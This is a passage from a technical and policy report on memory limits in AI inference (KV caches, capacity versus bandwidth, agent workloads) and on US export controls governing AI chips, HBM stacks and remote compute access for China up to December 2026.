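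|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516,096 | 52 GB | 9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 327,680 | 33 GB | 15 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95,232 | 9.5 GB | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 | 7.0 GB | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.09 GB | 5,600 |

Kimi K3, another Chinese model, keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache in 69 of its 93 layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that its cache for a million tokens takes up about 26 GB, compared with roughly 2.7 TB if all 93 layers used ordinary attention. The estimate assumes 512 numbers per layer because the developer has not published the size of the cached lists.

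Latent attention alone did not solve the capacity problem, because mixture-of-experts models need large batches. On H200s, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 6,600 users at once to keep the arithmetic units busy with its experts. At 100,000 tokens per user, their caches would take up 46 TB, the entire memory of about 330 H200s. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash sends each token to 6 of its 384 experts, half the share that DeepSeek-V3 uses, so it needs twice as many users, about 13,200. Their caches would take up only 1.2 TB, slightly more than the memory of one eight-chip server.

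The difference between the H100 and the H200 still matters when a model has a small cache. If the main network of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes up one byte per weight, eight H100s have 88 GB left, enough in theory for nearly 1,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens. Eight H200s have 576 GB left, enough for about 6,500. The H200 server therefore holds more than six times as many conversations as the H100 server. For Llama 3 70B it held twice as many, and the gap is larger here because the weights nearly fill the H100s.

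### Long contexts and agents

While designers were shrinking the cache per token, users were sending far more tokens. Early GPT models accepted 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, Llama 2 accepted 4,000 and Llama 3.1 accepted 128,000, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*. By 2026 Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 accepted a million. *MosaicKV* (2026) calculates that even the small, 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 needs 128 GB of cache to serve eight users with 128,000 tokens each, which is eight times the memory its weights need.

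Software agents are the main reason to expect contexts this long to be common. An agent works in a loop. At each step the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes into the context for the next step. Everything the agent reads, such as source files and error messages, stays in the context unless the surrounding software removes it.

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs for *TraceLab* from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The logs cover about 4,300 sessions and 350,000 calls to a model. In the median call, the model read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, received 875 new ones and wrote 214. The context grew in nearly every step, typically by well over a thousand tokens. In about a tenth of sessions, the context came close to the model's limit and the agent replaced it with a summary.

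If these calls had gone to Llama 3 70B, each would have needed about 39 GB of cache, and eight H100s could have held 12 agents at a time. The logs come from people in the researchers' own circle who were using agents to build research systems, so other users' sessions may well be shorter. But other measurements also suggest that agents use long contexts. In *Lachesis*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the average peak context was 29 times as long in agent tasks as in chatbot conversations. In the Claude Code traces that *CacheWise* (2026) analyses, the ratio of tokens read to tokens written was about 21 times that of chatbots, counting the whole context again at every turn.

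Agents also occupy memory while idle. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 179,000 sessions from one day of commercial use and found that sessions often waited minutes or hours between steps. An idle session uses no bandwidth or compute, but its cache must be kept somewhere for the agent to resume without delay. *Gandalf* (2026) reports that the active caches in a workload of long conversations and agents peaked at 8.6 TB, more than the combined memory of 100 H100s.

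Not all of that memory has to be HBM. An operator can move an idle cache to cheaper memory and bring it back later, or delete it and run prefill again. Deleting it frees memory but requires more arithmetic, sometimes much more. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the services found 95.7 percent of input tokens in the cache, and most of the misses came after a pause in which the user was reading or typing. These misses still made the services process 3.8 times as many tokens as the new input did. A country with plenty of arithmetic capacity and little memory could accept more of this recomputation, but it would still have to hold the caches of sessions that are generating text.

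### When capacity binds before bandwidth

Whether an operator runs out of capacity or bandwidth first depends on how fast the text has to appear. Suppose that each token may take at most T seconds. In that time the chips can read BT bytes, so the two limits on the number of users are

users allowed by capacity = (M − W) / s

users allowed by bandwidth = (BT − W) / s

Capacity is the lower limit whenever M is less than BT, that is, whenever T is longer than M / B, the time the chips need to read their whole memory once. This threshold does not depend on the size of the model or the length of the conversations. It is 24 milliseconds for the H100, or 42 tokens per second, and 29 milliseconds for the H200, or 34 tokens per second. An operator runs out of memory before bandwidth only if it can accept slower text than this.

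For Llama 3 70B and conversations of 100,000 tokens, the limits on the number of users are:

| Speed promised to each user | Eight H100s: bandwidth | Eight H100s: capacity | Eight H200s: bandwidth | Eight H200s: capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 36 | 15 | 54 | 30 |
| 100 tokens per second | 3 | 15 | 7 | 30 |

At the promised 20 tokens per second, the H100s have enough bandwidth to read the caches of 36 users but only enough memory to hold 15. The operator cannot use the spare bandwidth to serve more users, so the 15 get their text faster than promised.

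The limit study shows the same pattern. The baseline chip in the study needs about 24 milliseconds to read its 96 GB of memory. When Davies and colleagues had eight of these chips serve as many users of Llama 3 70B as they could hold, each user got 43 tokens per second with contexts of either 4,000 or 128,000 tokens. But total output fell from 48,000 tokens per second with the shorter contexts to 1,500 with the longer ones, because the chips could hold only about a thirtieth as many users.

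People reading along usually don't need more than 42 tokens per second, but operators may want to offer faster output. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median normalized speed was 47 tokens per second for Claude and 34 for Codex. Claude's speed is above the H100's threshold and Codex's is below it, although the logs don't record which chips produced the text.

Memory capacity is most clearly the limit in batch work, where nobody is waiting for the output. Yang and colleagues simulated a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and contexts of 128,000 tokens, and allowed each step to take nine times as long as on a reference system. The memory was full when steps were taking only 21 to 25 percent of the time allowed. They then replaced half of the HBM stacks with stacked flash memory, which holds far more and can be read at a similar speed. Output rose to at least four times that of the better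 of two conventional servers, one with HBM alone and one that also used ordinary server memory. The simulated chips had the same arithmetic speed throughout, so this is good evidence that capacity had been the limit, at least under such a loose deadline.

The M / B threshold holds only if the chips read every byte of cache in every step, but models with sparse attention read only part of it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads 512 selected entries for each long-range layer and, beyond those, mainly the much smaller index keys. This saves bandwidth but no space, because any entry might be relevant to the next token and all of them must stay in memory. Capacity can therefore run out first even when each token takes less time than M / B. Idle sessions can also make capacity run out first if the operator leaves their caches in HBM. Communication delays between chips make bandwidth more likely to be the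 limit, because they use up part of the time allowed for each token and leave less for reading.

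## How limits on processing power left inference chips available

BIS has restricted the sale of finished AI chips to China since October 2022, but until April 2025 it set no limit on how fast those chips could read their memory. The rules limited arithmetic speed and, for the first year, the speed of the links between chips. In 2024, Nvidia was therefore able to sell China a chip that was slow at arithmetic but good at decode.

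### What the rules of 2022 and 2023 measured

The October 2022 rule added advanced chips to the US list of controlled goods under the code 3A090. The entry covered only chips that met two thresholds. A chip's processing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. The second threshold excluded transfers to and from "volatile memories", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest of the rule. HBM is a volatile memory, meaning that it loses its contents without power, so traffic between a logic die and its HBM did not count towards the 600 GB per second.

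Multiplying by the number of bits makes the arithmetic score about the same in every number format, because most chips double their speed when the numbers have half as many bits. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and scores 4,992 either way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the control to any computer containing such a chip, so a seller could not avoid it by shipping whole servers.

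Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with chip-to-chip links that ran at 400 GB per second. It did not change their memory bandwidth or their speed in the number formats that AI uses. Slow links matter most in training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but these were still fast enough to be useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the agency tightened the rule after learning that some uncontrolled chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The agency's stated concern was training, and it again based the new thresholds on arithmetic performance.

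Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old score with total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. MacTOPS must be the rate for dense arithmetic, and if a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. An H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

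The 2023 rule also introduced a second measure:

performance density = TPP / area of the logic dies in square millimetres

The area includes only dies with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added this measure so that buyers could not assemble the same processing power from many small chips. The H100's performance density is about 19. For data-centre chips, the thresholds were:

| What the exporter needed | TPP | Performance density |
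|---|---|---|
| A licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| A licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| A licence, or advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| A licence, or advance notice to BIS | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The last two rows cover chips that perform just below the restricted threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. An exporter could ship these chips if it notified BIS first and BIS did not object.

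The revised entry contains no test of link speed, although BIS says in a reply to public comments in the same document that it kept the test. The 2023 rule mentioned HBM only as a warning sign for chip factories. If a customer ordered a product with HBM of any speed and more than 50 billion transistors, the factory had to investigate before shipping it, because the product probably needed a licence.

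### What Nvidia kept in the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 percent below 2,400. The chip uses the same large die as the H100 with many of the arithmetic units turned off. The disabled units still count as die area, so its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold in the last row of the table.

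The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but more memory bandwidth (4.0 TB per second versus 3.35) and more memory (96 GB versus 80). Both chips' links run at 900 GB per second. Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by that measure, even though it has 1.2 times the memory bandwidth.

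The earlier example of Llama 3 70B on eight H100s shows how much this matters. Eight H20s read the 140 GB of weights in 4.4 milliseconds, while the H100s need 5.2. But the H20s take 0.12 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for each user's token, almost seven times as long as the H100s. If the chips read only weights, the two servers would ideally produce:

| Batch size | Eight H20s (tokens per second) | Eight H100s (tokens per second) |
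|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 191 |
| 32 | 7,300 | 6,100 |
| 64 | 8,500 | 12,300 |
| 295 | 8,500 | 56,500 |

The H20's ridge point is 148 / 4.0 = 37 operations per byte, so its output stops growing at a batch size of 37. Up to that point, the H20s produce 19 percent more than the H100s. The H100s overtake them at a batch size of 45 and produce almost seven times as much at large enough batches.

KV caches change the result, because they add far more reading than arithmetic. With each server holding as many conversations as fit in its memory, the ideal figures are:

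| Context per user | H20s: users | H20s: tokens per second | H100s: users | H100s: tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 467 | 7,900 | 372 | 15,600 |
| 16,000 tokens | 119 | 5,000 | 95 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 19 | 800 | 15 | 640 |

Above about 12,000 tokens per user, the H20s are faster than the H100s at every batch size. At 16,000 tokens and beyond, they serve about a quarter more users at once and produce about a quarter more text. A government that banned the H100 and allowed the H20 would therefore have allowed the better chip for inference at these lengths.

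Prefill narrows or removes that lead. The 1,500-token letter from the earlier example takes the H100s 27 milliseconds to process and the H20s 177. Agents need prefill too, even when most of their context is already in the cache. If a full server of each kind ran Llama 3 70B and handled calls like the median one in Zhu and colleagues' coding-agent logs, the time per call would ideally be:

| | Eight H20s | Eight H100s |
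|---|---|---|
| Prefill of the new tokens | 0.33 s | 0.05 s |
| The call's share of decode | 0.32 s | 0.40 s |

A server that ran prefill and decode one after the other would finish about 44 percent more calls with H100s than with H20s. If the two jobs overlapped perfectly, with prefill using the arithmetic units while decode was limited by memory bandwidth, the two servers would finish almost the same number of calls. An operator with other chips for prefill could keep the H20s for decode, where they have the advantage.

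The H20's advantage also depends on the model's form of attention. The chip's ridge point for 8-bit numbers is 74 operations per byte, while DeepSeek-V3's latent attention approaches about 512 at long contexts. The H20's limited arithmetic speed would therefore severely slow this part of the work, which an H100 could run at close to full arithmetic speed. The H20 is a strong chip for long conversations with Llama or Qwen-2.5, but much less so with DeepSeek-V3.

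### Seven chips compared

The table below gives speeds for dense arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. The figures for the Ascend 950 chips come from Epoch AI, as do the memory figures for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. The 910C cannot calculate directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the table gives its approximate speed with 8-bit integers.

| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Capacity (GB) | Ridge point (operations/byte) | TPP |
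|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 96 | 74 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 591 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 141 | 412 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 288 | 563 | 54,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500 | 3.2 | 128 | 470 | 12,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 1.6 | 128 | 625 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 4.0 | 144 | 250 | 8,000 |

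At 8 bits per weight, each user in a batch adds two operations per byte, so reading and arithmetic take equal time when the batch size is half the ridge point. That batch size is 37 for the H20 and 295 for the H100, the same as at 16 bits. The B300's TPP comes from its 4-bit speed of 13,500 trillion operations per second, which is three times its 8-bit speed rather than the usual two times.

The H20 has by far the lowest TPP in the table, but only the H200 and B300 have more bandwidth, and the Ascend 950DT has the same amount. The 950PR has over three times the H20's arithmetic speed but less than half its bandwidth, which suits it to prefill.

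The gap between American and Chinese chips also depends on the measure. The B300 has nearly seven times the TPP of the 950DT but only twice the bandwidth and memory capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 costs about $40,000 and the 950DT about $20,000, although there is no authoritative price for the 950DT. At those prices, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar.

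Published specifications probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. The 910C has about 76 percent of the H100's TPP and 96 percent of its memory bandwidth. But McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60 percent as well. Epoch AI attributes part of such shortfalls to Huawei's less mature software.

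### The first limits on memory bandwidth

BIS first restricted the memory bandwidth of finished chips in April 2025, through notices to individual companies instead of a published rule. Nvidia disclosed on 15 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government told Nvidia it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and did not mention inference. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

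The Financial Times reported the thresholds that month from a notice Intel had sent to its Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if it had DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB per second, input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700. Every chip in the table above, even the 950PR, exceeds the DRAM threshold.

Designers can aim just below a bandwidth limit, just as they can with an arithmetic limit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia's RTX6000D, another chip for China, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second and used GDDR, the type of memory found in graphics cards, instead of HBM. But a chip at this limit is far worse at decode than the H20. Under the 2023 arithmetic limit, Nvidia could offer China 119 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth. The April 2025 limit reduced this to 42 percent without a licence.

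The administration kept the licence requirement but soon changed how BIS treated applications. Nvidia announced in mid-July that the government had assured it of licences for the H20, and the first followed in August. President Donald Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

China's government then discouraged its companies from buying the H20. McGuire infers that this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips, because Chinese production was so far below demand that any American chip would have helped. The government could also have been protecting Huawei's market, even if this hurt Chinese AI companies somewhat.

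### The H200 and the ceiling of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. The H200 has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed, as measured by TPP, but only 20 percent more memory bandwidth and 47 percent more memory capacity.

The H200's advantage over the H20 therefore depends on the workload. In the Llama 3 example, eight H200s with their memory full of 100,000-token conversations produce 29 percent more text than eight H20s. With 4,096-token conversations, they produce about 25,000 tokens per second, three times as many as the H20s. For prefill and training, the advantage approaches the full factor of 6.7. McGuire's objections to the sale accordingly focus on training and total processing power. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in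 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would equal three million H100s in arithmetic speed and 4.3 million in memory bandwidth.

McGuire compares the H200, which the administration permitted, with the B30A, a smaller version of Nvidia's Blackwell for the Chinese market that Trump declined to approve. The H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth. It also carries HBM3E, which the United States does not let companies sell to China as separate stacks.

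The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the H200 decision a rule on 15 January. This was the change from presumption of denial to case-by-case review mentioned earlier, and it added memory bandwidth to the published rules for finished chips. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second. The document lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second, so the bureau appears to have set the limits just above it.

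Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which the chip can exchange data with all its DRAM, whether or not that memory is in the same package. The definition includes GDDR as well as HBM, so a designer cannot lower the figure by switching between them. If the chip can also reach memory through its links to other chips, the exporter must count that traffic as DRAM bandwidth unless it has already counted it as "interconnect bandwidth".

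The ceilings leave ample room for inference. Compared with the H100, they allow 33 percent more TPP but 94 percent more memory bandwidth. The bandwidth ceiling is also far above the 1,400 GB per second at which chips needed a licence in April 2025. Memory capacity has no ceiling, which is a notable omission if the purpose is to limit deployment. The exporter must still report the amount of DRAM in the package, and an independent laboratory must confirm it.

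Several other conditions restrict what a company can sell:

- The chip must already have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- The total TPP of a given chip shipped to China may not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Since the comparison is between identical chips, this also limits their total memory bandwidth and capacity to half of the US amount.
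- Exports must not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips for US customers.
- A laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment before export.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must describe the security of the site.

The first two conditions discourage companies from making another chip only for China, like the H20. Such a chip would have no US sales, so a limit of half its US sales would allow no exports. Sellers also face a 25 percent tariff, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a commentary by the data-centre contractor Introl. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year under the new policy.

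The bandwidth ceiling affects only how BIS reviews licence applications. Under the published entry, whether a chip needs a licence still depends on its TPP and performance density. A new chip with the H20's arithmetic speed and twice its bandwidth would fall outside that entry, and BIS would have to issue notices like those of April 2025 to stop its export.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on servers in another country. US rules allowed this when McGuire was writing in December 2025. Renting abroad can work well for inference because the operator needs to send only text between the user and the server. A distant server adds some delay to each request but does not slow the chips.

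The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the agency's press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "Super intelligence" is the government's term for artificial intelligence under a recent executive order.

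The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on social media. BIS emphasises training advanced models but also mentions running them. The licence requirement depends on the amount of computing power rather than its use, so it also covers rented inference.

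The threshold for "significant" is a total TPP of 12,000,000 in a single data centre, or across several that share their work as one system (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). About 760 H100s, 760 H200s or 220 B300s would reach it. The rule sets no threshold for memory bandwidth or capacity, so how much inference a Chinese customer can rent below the limit depends on the chip. A customer at the limit running Llama 3 70B could hold about 1,400 conversations of 100,000 tokens each in memory on H100s, and about 2,800 on H200s.

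The control applies only to chips in the 3A090 entry and to computers that contain them. It does not cover separate HBM stacks, which are subject to another control, or chips below the entry's thresholds. An overseas data centre full of H20s would therefore need no licence under this rule, although 5,000 H20s would match the total TPP of 760 H100s and have eight times their memory bandwidth.

Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of these older arrangements could be challenged. BIS's main threat is to cut off future supplies, which should matter a great deal to a growing cloud company but less to one that plans to keep running the chips it has and buy no more American ones.

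The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced.

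### The position in December 2026

These are the main rules for finished chips:

| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Chip below the 2023 thresholds, to China | No licence under the published entry, but BIS can require one by notice to the company |
| H200, MI325X or slower controlled chip, from the United States to China | Licence, with case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January conditions |
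| The same chip, from another country to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| B300 or another chip above either January ceiling, to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip, to a Chinese company's site outside China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Any controlled chip, to an overseas data centre that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | Licence, with case-by-case review |

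In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China or with Chinese parent companies had remained in force while the Bureau was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress has considered going further. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22, Introl reports. Existing law authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, so the November rule applies its licence requirement to shipments of chips and to later changes in their use. The bill would also give BIS authority over remote access, which would give restrictions on existing data centres a firmer legal basis. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would allow Congress to block individual chip exports, much as it can block arms sales.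 Either bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

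## What the December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory restricts

The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted finished chips but placed no countrywide limit on HBM sales to China, so a Chinese company could still design its own AI chip and buy the memory for it abroad. Huawei bought its HBM stacks from the same suppliers as Nvidia, mainly Samsung, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. BIS blocked most of this trade with a rule that took effect on 2 December 2024.

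The rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), gives as one reason that "the full capabilities of the processor cannot be realized" if processors get faster and memory does not keep up. BIS calls HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale", whereas its earlier chip rules had focused on training. Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, and BIS's immediate aim in restricting it was "to slow PRC [People's Republic of China] attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production".

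Exporters had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the HBM provisions, and Chinese buyers stocked up in the four weeks before that deadline. Shipments already in transit on 6 January 2025 could still go ahead if they arrived by 3 February.

### How the rule measures memory

The rule adds a paragraph for memory, 3A090.c, to the entry that already covered advanced chips. It applies to HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB per second per square millimetre:

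memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack / area of the stack

The area is the stack's footprint, or the package's footprint if the stack has its own package. Read literally, this definition would let a seller bring an HBM3 stack down to the threshold by sealing it in a package about 20 millimetres square, though BIS would presumably treat that as evasion.

BIS chose bandwidth density over bandwidth per stack so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. Space beside the logic die is scarce, so a chip's total bandwidth depends on how much bandwidth fits into each square millimetre of that space. The measure also separates HBM from ordinary memory. A GDDR7 chip for graphics cards supplies about 128 GB per second from a package of roughly 170 square millimetres, or about 0.8 GB per second per square millimetre.

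The entry covers any DRAM above the threshold, whatever its capacity and even if the manufacturer uses its own format instead of the industry's HBM standards. The licence requirement also applies to software and technical knowledge for HBM, but not to sharing that knowledge with foreign nationals inside the United States.

The table below gives each generation's density, calculated from the maximum bandwidths that Ma and Patterson list and from typical stack areas, which vary a little between manufacturers. The last column gives the stack area at which the density would fall to 3.3, a second threshold in the rule.

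| Generation | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area that would give a density of 3.3 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 92 | 3.3 | 93 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | 140 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | 248 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 121 | 10.4 | 380 |

All four generations are well above 2, which fits BIS's statement that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold. The exact area matters only for HBM2, which has a density of 3.34 at its top speed, just over the second threshold. A slower version with 256 GB per second has a density of 2.8. Nvidia's V100 ran its HBM2 stacks at about 225 GB per second each, or 2.4.

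The rule's country-wide licence requirement begins at 2, and 3.3 is the upper limit of an exception to it. CSIS mentions only 3.3 and describes it as the point at which country-wide controls begin. The practical result is close to what CSIS describes. Companies can sell most HBM2 to China under strict conditions, but they need a licence for any shipment that fails one of those conditions. They also need a licence for anything newer, which BIS will probably refuse. Government officials confirmed to CSIS that they intended to allow HBM2.

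### The exception for slower stacks

License Exception HBM lets a company ship stacks with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre without applying for a licence. Its conditions mainly require the company to track the memory until it is inside a finished chip.

The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of partner countries. South Korea is in that group, so all three major suppliers qualify. The buyer must be the company that designs the finished chip, and no other restriction may bar it from receiving the memory. This excludes Huawei, which is on the Entity List of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with US-controlled goods. The exporter may not sell through distributors and must send the stacks directly to the site that will package them with the logic dies. That site cannot be a Chinese facility that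 also produces advanced chips.

The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. If the owner is from the United States or a partner country, which here includes Taiwan, the site only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. A Chinese-owned site must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them and then forwards the chips to the designer.

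Suppose Samsung sends 10,000 stacks of HBM2 to a Chinese-owned site. If the chips that come back contain fewer than 9,900 stacks, the discrepancy is over 1 percent, and Samsung must resolve it before releasing the chips or sending any more HBM to that designer or site. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

The finished chip must also stay below the thresholds for total processing performance and performance density. These thresholds limit how fast the chip calculates, not how its owner uses it, although CSIS describes the condition as a ban on using the memory for AI. A designer could therefore combine HBM2 with a processor as slow as the H20's and use the chip for inference. It would be weak for that purpose, because six HBM2 stacks with 256 GB per second each would supply 1.5 TB per second, 38 percent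 of the H20's bandwidth.

The exception also gives China little it could not make itself. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, was producing second-generation HBM. It said the controls aimed to deny China anything better than it could manufacture.

### Chinese buyers and South Korean sellers

Exporters need a licence to send controlled stacks to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. CSIS counts 24 countries under embargo, including Iran, Russia, North Korea and Venezuela. A separate provision covers companies with headquarters or a parent company in one of these places, wherever they take delivery. Huawei therefore cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

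BIS applies a presumption of denial for Chinese companies and a presumption of approval for foreign companies operating in China, so an American or South Korean company can still supply its own plant there. A temporary general licence, which BIS set to expire on 31 December 2026, also lets such plants assemble and test products containing HBM without individual licences. The final user must be outside China if the product is itself a controlled AI chip, but uncontrolled products such as consumer electronics can go anywhere that other export rules allow.

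The licence requirement for HBM covers fewer countries than the one for finished chips. A South Korean company can ship HBM3E to a non-Chinese buyer in Vietnam without a US licence if no other restriction applies. The control's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the seller knows who the real buyer is.

US export law does not ordinarily apply to goods that a South Korean company makes in South Korea and sells to China. The foreign direct product rule extends it to such goods in two situations:

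- Someone made the item directly from certain US technology or software.
- The item comes from a factory in which a major piece of equipment is itself a product of such technology.

According to CSIS, Samsung and SK Hynix use US equipment to make all their chips, so their HBM falls under the rule. BIS considers US tools so common in chip factories that, for a related provision, it presumes any chip was made with at least one of them. South Korea has no exemption for HBM.

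The rule's long reach is practical because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all HBM. CSIS points out that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends on companies to police their own sales. For HBM, it mainly needs the cooperation of these three. All three rely on US equipment and on customers such as Nvidia, and would risk losing both by breaking the rule. A Chinese buyer refused by all three has no other sizeable foreign supplier.

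Concentration helps much less once the memory has left the manufacturer, because any number of traders can resell it. It also gives the United States no control over HBM that a Chinese company makes and sells in China. CXMT had begun limited production of HBM3E by late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since changed some of the surrounding rules. In February 2025 it corrected a licence requirement that it had added to the 3A090 entry a month earlier. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which exempts the HBM entry by name, kept a worldwide scope for the foreign direct product rule that covers advanced computing items. The HBM entry was therefore still in force then.

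### Memory inside a finished chip

The HBM entry does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. BIS classifies the whole package as a chip and judges it by its processing performance. In early 2025 Nvidia could therefore ship an H20 with 96 GB of HBM3 to China without a licence, while Samsung needed a licence to send a Chinese customer one stack of the same memory.

BIS defends this division by saying that its concern is HBM sold as a "stand-alone commodity" and that the rules on finished chips adequately cover the rest. That is reasonable if the purpose is to hold back Huawei's chip production, because Huawei cannot easily build an Ascend from the memory in an H20. It is less convincing if the purpose is to limit how much AI China can deploy, because a stack of HBM adds the same bandwidth to a data centre whether it arrives inside an American chip or a Chinese company packages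 it.

Licences to export finished chips such as the H200 can allow a lot of memory into China. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM3E, so a licence for 100,000 of them would allow in 600,000 stacks.

The rule excludes packaged memory only if the package's dominant function is processing. HBM attached to a logic die that serves only as its control interface still counts as HBM, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by adding a controller. A package with a very simple processor is harder to classify, and AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese companies exploited this ambiguity.

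### Controls on the tools for making HBM

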